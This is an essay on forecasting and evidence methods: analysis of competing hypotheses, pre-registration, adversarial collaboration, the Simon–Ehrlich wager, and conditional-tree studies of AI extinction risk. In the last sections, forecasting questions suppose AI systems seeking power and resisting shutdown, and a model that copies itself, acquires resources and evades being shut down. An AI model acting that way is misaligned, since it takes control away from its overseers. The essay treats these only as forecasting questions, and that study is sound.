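If people choose evidence well when both figures are in front of them, a form that puts them there might improve their judgment. Intelligence services have used such a form for decades. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already favoured. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. She rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and deletes items that do not distinguish between the hypotheses. Then she adds up only the negative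 ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely. Finally she checks how far her conclusion depends on a few items and lists indicators to watch for. (The Indicators Validator applies a similar matrix to events that have not yet happened.)

Counting only negative ratings can favour the hypothesis that the evidence supports less. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rule ranks B higher because B's negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2. Suppose that the five ratings from −2 to 2 stand for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the items are independent, the evidence has a probability of 0.066 under A and 0.026 under B, so it favours A by 2.5 to 1. Mandel and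 colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of Popper. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single report seldom refutes a hypothesis about what one government is doing.

The method also has no step for base rates and does not define "consistent". An analyst may take the word to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence.

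### What happened when analysts used it

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "surprisingly effective" and "proven". A 2004 US law required the intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, of which this is among the best known, but few people had tested them by then. In January 2000 Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force, published the results of experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. He concluded that analysis would benefit from more structured methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2006). But structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of his two experiments and had little effect in the other, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce.

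In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, tested Heuer's method on 24 people. The method reduced the tendency to read new evidence as support for a first idea, but only among participants with no background in intelligence. The intelligence professionals had shown less of this bias to begin with.

The most informative test involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of training in the method and told them to use it. The other half received the training only after the experiment and could work however they liked. Every analyst read about a region with four tribes, Acanda (5 percent of the population), Bango (20 percent), Conda (30 percent) and Dengo (45 percent). They had to judge which tribe a man captured by the government belonged to, using 12 facts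 about him, such as his age and languages. They knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the 12 facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46 percent for Conda, 31 percent for Dengo, 15 percent for Bango and 8 percent for Acanda.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' written working from the same experiment, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

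| Measure | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Correlation of rated with actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
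| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The method did not make the analysts more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that it may do harm, but the difference in error could easily be due to chance. Their data are compatible with effects ranging from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 11, which rules out a large improvement.

Ignoring the sizes of the tribes was a serious mistake. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored these base rates would have given Acanda, the smallest tribe, a probability of 36 percent and Conda 33 percent.

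The trained analysts were, however, much better at recognising which facts distinguished the tribes, which would help a forecaster choose indicators. But those who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate than the rest of their group, so the skill did not carry over into weighing the evidence. A forecaster might therefore use a matrix to choose indicators and Bayes' rule to combine them. This advice rests on one task, in which the analysts were given every probability.

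Defenders of the method can fairly reply that the trained analysts did not follow it. Only five of them counted just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), an experiment with 191 law students, participants also failed to apply the method properly, and only about a third of the trained students reported using the matrix. Defenders can also point out that both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias to correct. These experiments therefore test training in the method more than the method itself. Still, training is what an intelligence service pays for, and analysts under deadline seem unlikely to follow the steps more faithfully than volunteers in an experiment.

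The other answer is that real problems are messier than the experimental task. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should help with a hard one. Their reply is persuasive for weighing evidence, but less so for thinking of hypotheses, which Heuer also wanted to improve. The task listed all four tribes, and 48 of the 50 analysts wrote all of them down, so it could not have shown that the method helps people think of hypotheses.

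### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities after the analysts had given them. The four tribes covered every possibility, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest set that did. Answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30, for example, would become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61 percent.

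Most of that gain required no knowledge of the tribes. When the researchers put random numbers through the same procedure, averaging reduced the error by about as much, because the average of many random answers is close to 25 percent for each tribe. Someone who answered 25 percent for all four tribes would have been wrong by about 13 points, less than the typical analyst even after correction. The analysts' judgment accounts for the difference between 13 points and 9.

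Averaging helped more with ranking the tribes. Individual analysts' rankings were only weakly related to the correct one, but the averaged ranking improved steadily as the group grew. Averaging random answers did not improve their ranking at all. Most of the reduction in error came with as few as three people, so a forecaster can get much of it by asking two colleagues to estimate the same probabilities separately.

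### Does structure make reasoning easier to check?

Supporters of structured techniques say the techniques have aims besides accuracy. Heuer's chapter recommends the matrix to analysts who want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. Artner and colleagues also report the argument that readers can challenge reasoning they can see.

Dhami and colleagues tested whether analysts' conclusions matched their own working. Among the trained analysts, 16 of 25 reached a final conclusion that matched their matrix. Among the untrained, all 16 whose working could be checked were consistent with it. This comparison may overstate the untrained group's consistency, because the other nine left no scoring to compare with their conclusions. If all nine had been inconsistent, the two groups would have been equal. The matrix therefore makes an analyst's work easier to check, and the check showed that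 more than a third of the matrices did not explain the conclusions that followed them.

A matrix can also hide why people disagree. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five reports count weakly against hypothesis A and that three reports count more strongly against B. Each gives A a total of −5, but they differ over how strong a report must be to score −2, so their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst therefore finds A more likely, the second finds a tie and the third finds B more likely. If they wrote probabilities in the cells instead, they could see that they agreed about the evidence.

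Artner and colleagues read 63 published intelligence papers and found signs of structured techniques in 18. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the rest tended to assume that current trends would continue. The main judgment of one paper without such techniques was a tautology that no event could falsify. Papers built around a check of their assumptions separated assumptions from judgments most clearly. But in one sample, most papers with scenarios did not explain how their writers had arrived at them. The reviewers knew which papers used the techniques, and did not assess whether any paper's forecasts came true. They stressed that their sample was too small for general conclusions. They also found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. Nobody interviewed in 2014 described an agency that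 measured this routinely.

### Indicators as a technique

Artner and colleagues count indicators among the four most common structured techniques, but none of the experiments they describe tested a list of indicators. The British experiment comes closer, because the last step of Heuer's method is to list future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion. Seven of the 25 trained analysts listed none. The other 18 listed 68 in total, of which 22 could support their conclusion, 19 could undermine it and 27 could do either, depending on circumstances. The analysts did not look only for support, which is what the theory of confirmation bias would predict. The captured man was fictional, so nobody could check whether the indicators worked.

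The 27 that could go either way are useful only if the analyst writes down beforehand which result would count for the conclusion and which against it.

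## Pre-registration and what changes when predictions are fixed in advance

In 1866 the logician John Venn described a man who fired at a barn door, chalked a target around the bullet hole, and then told people he had hit the centre from a hundred yards. Venn thought that people often deceive themselves in the same way. An analyst does so if she sees an indicator's result before deciding whether it counts for or against the claim.

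To pre-register a study, a researcher records and dates a prediction, its measure and its method of analysis before seeing the data. In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan proposed a central registry for just one of these choices, whether a statistical test would look for an effect in one direction or both. Researchers now post whole plans on public sites such as the Open Science Framework, which timestamps each plan.

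### What a registration has to fix

The hypothetical question about 100 pairs of short stories already had a date and a threshold, but a registration needs several other entries to bind its author.

| What to fix | Example | What the author could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Readers prefer stories by people to stories by a named AI model | Say later that she meant expert readers |
| Measure | Number of pairs in which most of the panel prefers the human story | Report ratings of originality instead |
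| Threshold | 60 pairs | Call 54 pairs a success |
| Analysis | Every pair counts, and a tied vote goes to the model | Leave out pairs with a weak human story |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 pairs | Stop as soon as the count looks good |
| Date | Plan posted before the panel starts reading, result by 31 December 2028 | Write the prediction after seeing early votes |
| Result that counts against the claim | 55 pairs or fewer | Call every unwelcome result inconclusive |

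The author can work out the last entry by comparing the claim with the rival hypothesis. Suppose the claim implies that the human story has a 65 percent chance of winning each pair, and the rival is that readers have no preference. A count of 60 or more is about 31 times as likely under the claim as under the rival, and a count of 55 or fewer is about 35 times as likely under the rival as under the claim. Counts from 56 to 59 are about equally likely under both, so she can state in advance that they would be inconclusive.

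Each choice a researcher leaves open makes a success more likely even if the claim is false. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist. A success is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 16. If the researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports whichever succeeds, the chance of at least one false success rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. Similarly, a researcher who tests the data at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5 percent test will report a nonexistent effect about 19 percent of the time.

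### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

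Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported those 12 trials as successes.

However, nobody assigned trials to registration at random. The registered trials were also the recent ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 might explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary care, which leave a new treatment less to add, or the institute's closer involvement in later trials. Their table also shows that 12 of the 25 registered trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Registration cannot have shaped the original design of those trials,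 although it may have limited what the investigators could report at the end.

Psychology has a similar gap between ordinary papers and registered reports. Before anyone collects data for a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the idea to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s, whose editor, Martin Johnson, reviewed studies before they began.

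Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. When nearly every published hypothesis succeeds, a success is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. If half of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were true, at least 92 percent of the false ones must have succeeded too, so a published success would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09. If half of the hypotheses in the registered reports were true, the observed 44 percent could come from tests that detected 83 percent of true effects and wrongly supported 5 percent of false hypotheses, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 17.

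This comparison isn't a randomised test either. Researchers choose the format, and may choose it for ideas they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers to reduce one source of difference. Registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses, but O'Mahony left the cause open.

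Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 non-pre-registered studies on related topics. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69 percent and 68 percent, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The difference from Scheel's result may mean that committing to publish failures matters more than committing to a plan. But the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because van den Akker and colleagues counted all of the hypotheses in a study and not just the first.

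The same problem can arise in forecasting. A forecaster who privately registers twenty predictions, each with every entry in the table, still misleads her readers if she publicises only those that came true, so she also has to commit to publishing every score.

### Rival theorists agree on a test

Supporters of competing theories often run separate experiments that suit their own side. In an adversarial collaboration, they design one experiment together and agree in advance how to interpret each result. Two groups of consciousness researchers did this, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results.

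The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is a leading proponent of global neuronal workspace theory. The theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role in this network. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the cortex.

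The mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, so the two sides committed to predictions about the brain regions where they disagreed. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) published these predictions two years before the final paper.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
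|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | At the back of the cortex, and adding the front does not help | In the prefrontal cortex | They could detect the kind of picture in both places, but its orientation almost only at the back |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front ignites when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted, but not for orientation. The front responded only when the picture appeared |
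| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The front and the back, briefly | The registered measure supported neither side |

The experiment had 256 participants: 120 were scanned with MRI, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds, and looked for two particular targets. The pictures were easy to see, so that neither side could blame a failure on a faint stimulus. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For the MRI and magnetic recordings, they refined their methods on a third of the data, added those methods to the registration, and then tested the predictions on the rest.

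Workspace theory failed most clearly in predicting a second ignition, a burst of activity when a picture disappears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and end of a picture. The method could detect this pattern, because it did so in ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared. In comments published with the results, Dehaene suggested that participants may have glanced at a picture and then thought about something else before it vanished. By Lakatos's standard, adding this assumption about attention is a good revision only if it predicts something new, for instance that the second burst will appear when people have to watch for the end of each picture.

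Integrated information theory's most direct failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. The theory's supporters emphasised in their comments that the back of the cortex had carried the content of experience and that adding the front had not improved detection. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledged that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas where the theory required synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This excuse is stronger than the one about attention because it identifies a known gap in the measurements, but both sides had accepted the combination of methods before they saw the results.

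Registration mattered most for the question about synchrony. After the agreed measure had supported neither theory, the researchers tried another and found brief connections between the front and back of the brain, as workspace theory predicted. They labelled this result exploratory. If they had been free to choose the measure afterwards, they could have reported it as a victory for workspace theory.

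The agreed criteria were lenient. A theory could often pass by succeeding on one feature, such as faces, even if it failed on others, and the researchers had no formula for combining results from different methods. They therefore declined to give a verdict. Both theories could also be wrong, so evidence against one does not necessarily support the other. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) adds that other theories share some of the tested predictions, so a result about the front of the brain may also count for or against theories not named in the experiment. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-authored, describes further experiments under way on monkeys and mice.

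### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich turned a long argument about population growth into a public bet. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make resources scarce, while Simon thought people would find new supplies and substitutes. Simon offered to bet on the prices of raw materials and, according to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, let Ehrlich choose both the materials and the period. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket rose, Simon would pay Ehrlich the increase, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon the decrease.

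Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque in October 1990 to settle their bet. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the real price of the basket had fallen by 36 percent. Because the two men had fixed the terms in advance, nobody could dispute who had won, but people have argued ever since about what the win showed.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet with the same five metals over other periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won most of the bets, and by a wide margin. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, reported one explanation for his 1990 loss, that the bet began when an oil shock had raised the price of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. Pooley and Tupy, who dispute that Simon was merely lucky, answered such analyses with prices from 1900 to 2019. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, examined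 the bet as if Simon had sold borrowed metals in the hope of buying them back for less. They argued that betting on only five materials was risky for him because a few prices can easily move against the general trend, but that Ehrlich would also have lost with a more varied basket.

These repetitions supply the base rate that the bet lacked. Industry did not run out of these metals in the twentieth century, yet Kiel and colleagues' figures show their real price rising over most ten-year periods. A rise was therefore likely even if Simon was right, so a win for Ehrlich would have been weak evidence of scarcity. Simon's win looks more impressive given that base rate, but less impressive given that the decade began near a peak in prices. Meadows reported an argument that Ehrlich had chosen the wrong indicator. Prices are a proxy for scarcity, but oil shocks and recessions also move them.

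Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a set of bets on other indicators, including one that there would be less fertile cropland per person in 2004 than in 1994. *Truth Serum* reports that researchers who scored the bets found no standard measure of fertile cropland but gave the point to Ehrlich and Schneider because the population had grown so much. Simon also expected the population to grow, so the result was nearly certain whichever side was right, and its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Ehrlich and Schneider came out ahead overall on the terms they had proposed, but the results shifted towards Simon when the researchers extended the closing date.

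### Vague plans, broken plans and weak theories

A dated plan can still be so vague that it barely constrains its author. The American Psychological Association gives one badge to papers with a pre-registered study and a different one if the registration includes an analysis plan, which implies that some registrations lack one. Some methodologists would use the word "pre-registration" only if researchers can show that they had no access to the data when they wrote the plan. Registered reports address vagueness by letting reviewers reject a plan that leaves too much open. A forecaster who isn't submitting to a journal can ask someone who disagrees with her to read the plan and look for results that she could still explain away.

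Researchers also depart from their plans, often for good reasons such as failed equipment or a mistake in the original analysis. FORRT, a group that produces teaching materials on open research, advises them to list every change and show how it affected the results. Van den Akker and colleagues did this after they dropped hypotheses that predicted no effect, which they had planned to include before realising that they made the comparison unfair. They reported the result both ways, and it hardly differed. Readers can't judge an undisclosed change unless someone compares the paper with its plan.

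Such a comparison led to a retraction. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86 percent of their replications of new findings had succeeded, and they credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications of 151 of 274 claims from earlier papers, or 55 percent. Protzko's co-authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration. The team stated that they had pre-registered all of their analyses. When a critic, Joseph Bak-Coleman, asked where the registration was, they could not say at first whether the analyses matched one, as *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) recounts.

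The public plan described a different study, which would test whether simply studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*). The results did not support that hypothesis, and the team moved most of them to a supplement. It built the paper around replicability instead, using measures and analyses it had not registered. The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024, citing "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among other reasons (quoted in *An own-goal in replication science*, 2024).

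The case shows that a claim of pre-registration means little until someone checks it. The registration still helped, because the critics could discover the change of subject only by reading the original plan. Jessica (2024), a reviewer in the journal's investigation, notes in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that referees had complained before publication about missing details of the pilot studies. The statistician Andrew Gelman commented below the post that a great many published papers share the faults the critics found, and that journals almost never retract them.

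There is also evidence against the worry that fixed plans produce dull research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers each compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in creativity or novelty. Researchers may also add unplanned analyses to a registered report if they label them as unplanned, as Ferrante and colleagues did.

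Pre-registration cannot repair a weak theory. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology could be replicated, the field might only collect unconnected results. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) complain that many proposals for reform rest on the same loose generalisations that reformers criticise. Supporters largely accept this limit. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) recommend registered reports but say the format is no universal cure for results that fail to replicate. Gelman replies that pre-registration helps indirectly, because it makes impressive results harder to get from a poor study and so gives researchers less reason to run one.

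## Forecasting studies that search for informative early questions

A forecaster can specify every detail of a prediction in advance and still learn little from the result if the prediction is only loosely related to what she wants to know. Since about 2020, forecasting researchers have tried to measure how closely the two are related. They take a question that nobody can settle for decades, look for questions that will be resolved within a few years, and ask how much the early answers should change a forecast of the distant outcome.

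### Clusters of questions

Governments often prepare for the distant future by writing scenarios. Planners pick a few large uncertainties, describe the futures that could follow and work out what they would do in each, but they rarely say how likely each one is. Forecasters give probabilities, but their accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining the two methods in *Foreign Affairs*. Forecasters would write clusters of near-term questions whose answers give "early, forecastable indications" of which scenario is emerging.

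The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) explains how the staff of a public forecasting site turn a strategic issue into forecasting questions. They break the issue into drivers, the factors that directly influence it. For each driver they choose signals, which are specific events or measurements that show where the driver is heading, and turn them into questions. For example, if the issue is whether an alliance will last until 2035, one driver might be trust between the allies, and a signal of trust might be whether they hold at least 20 joint exercises in 2028.

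A forecaster can learn from such a question before it closes. In the earlier example, she gave a cut in exercises a probability of 0.5, and her belief that the alliance was weakening would become 0.84 if the cut happened and 0.36 if it did not. If a crowd of good forecasters then raises the probability of a cut to 0.7, her belief should rise from 0.60 to 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.70. This assumes that whatever changed the crowd's mind is evidence about the alliance only because it is evidence about the exercises.

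After collecting the forecasts, the staff combine them into a report, a dashboard or an index, a step they call recomposition. Managers and subject experts advise on how the signals interact, but the initiative describes no formula for weighting them. Simply adding up the signals would be the kind of indicator counting that Grabo rejected.

### How to build a conditional tree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock works with, tried to measure how informative each signal is. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) looked for early questions that would help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

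A conditional tree begins with a person's current probability for the final question. The next level is an event that may happen by an earlier date, with one branch for yes and one for no. Each branch ends with the probability the person would then give to the final question. A tree can have several levels, and the probability of a later event depends on which branch led to it.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, mostly on AI safety or AI governance, and three were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The experts were not a representative sample, and 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10 percent.

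Each interviewee first gave a probability for extinction and talked about what might raise or lower it. The interviewer then asked which events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, would change that probability most. After brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best event, or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that event had happened. They repeated this for two later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions.

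The researchers admitted some mistakes. They first fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these suited people who expected rapid AI progress poorly, so they let interviewees choose their own. They also forgot to ask how likely each event was. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the interview may have encouraged this.

A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick judgments, among others, to choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered three or six questions each. The quick round was a poor filter, since it had eliminated the question that the superforecasters scored highest once the researchers brought it back in a supplementary survey.

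### The score, with an example

The researchers called their measure the "percentage of maximum value of information". It is the expected information of the early question, divided by the person's present uncertainty about the final one. Write U for the final outcome and c for the early event. Then

score = [P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))] / h(P(U)).

Here h is the uncertainty in bits, as before, and D measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p:

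D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Scores range from zero for a question that would not change the forecast to 100 percent for one that would settle the final outcome. Dividing by h makes scores comparable between people who start out nearly certain and people who do not.

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent. He gave a 0.5 percent chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, travel or the like. If that happened, he would raise his probability of extinction to 10 percent. If it does not happen, his probability must therefore be (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about 0.05 percent.

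For the yes branch, D(0.1, 0.001) is 0.53 bits. For the no branch it is only 0.0002 bits, because the probability falls only from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The expected information is 0.005 × 0.53 + 0.995 × 0.0002, or about 0.0029 bits. His initial uncertainty was h(0.001), or 0.0114 bits, so the question would remove an expected 25 percent of it. The cut in exercises would remove about 19 percent of the alliance forecaster's uncertainty.

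The score depends heavily on a number that he could hardly have estimated well. If he had said his probability would rise to 2 percent instead of 10, the question would have scored less than 3 percent.

### Which questions scored best

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. The last two come from forecasting platforms, websites where the public forecasts events.

| Question | Closes | Superforecasters | Experts |
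|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel then finds the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of accounts, elections or travel | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
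| Specialists judge extinction-level germs possible and affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High spending on AI, with little progress or political interest in safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

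Even the best of these questions would remove only a small part of anyone's uncertainty, and several averages depend on one person. The superforecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.6 percent in the second row, and the other seven averaged about half a percent. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

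The two groups would also react in opposite ways if nobody had built a capable and aligned system by 2070. The experts would be more worried about extinction, while the superforecasters would on average be slightly less worried. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the absence as a sign that nobody had built a highly capable system at all. If a forecaster listed "no aligned system" as an indicator without saying which view it would support, both sides could count it as evidence for their own.

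Experts found the distant questions far more informative. Their scores for questions closing in 2050 or later averaged 5.9 percent, about nine times the 0.63 percent average for those closing by 2030. Early signs are usually weaker evidence, as the alliance example suggested. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed between the two periods.

To test whether the interviews had produced more informative questions, the researchers compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions closing by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later ones they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

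The comparison favours the interview questions in some ways. Only the superforecasters took part, and some of the 13 questions were on the list because the same people had scored them highly in the quick round. Without the one extreme answer, the ratio would fall from nine to about six. The experts rated only two of the platform questions, and they ranked one of them, on machines matching human intelligence, third among all the questions they saw. Most platform users want to forecast something important or entertaining, so it would be surprising if the most popular questions were also the most informative.

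Seven superforecasters then built a full tree from four high-scoring questions. They gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of answers and to extinction under each, which avoids treating overlapping signs as independent. On average, they would raise their probability of extinction about elevenfold if all four events happened and cut it to about a third of its starting value if none did. Their starting average was by then 0.94 percent, up from 0.25 percent in the main survey, mostly because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates within a year. When a forecaster's starting estimate moves that much without any of the listed events occurring, small differences between indicators mean little.

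The method also takes a lot of work, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They warn against reading much into their rankings because they surveyed few people, chose groups that differed in both profession and opinion, and asked about time horizons over which nobody has shown that forecasts are reliable.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about a distant outcome because they expect different things in the next few years, the answers to early questions should bring them closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics about the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about it and had expertise in the field. The researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100,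 meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A clairvoyant could answer that question, but no forecaster will see it fully scored.

The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the public and political response to recent AI models rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

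The groups also searched for cruxes, early questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250, made quick forecasts on 33, and studied four in depth. The best one for narrowing the disagreement asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without these abilities appearing.

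The researchers measured the value of the best early question by pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculating how far apart the two would be, on average, once they knew the answer. For the median pair, the gap would shrink by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This estimate relies on the participants' own predictions of how they would react.

The two groups expected similar things in the very long run. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being, the median forecast was 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the sceptics. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. With views like these, events up to 2030 can surprise neither side. The same may be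 true of two people who argue about whether taste remains human, if one expects the change within 20 years and the other within 400.

Each group also found it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. That is reasonable if the peers would be responding to new evidence, but the group would learn nothing if its members were all waiting for one another.

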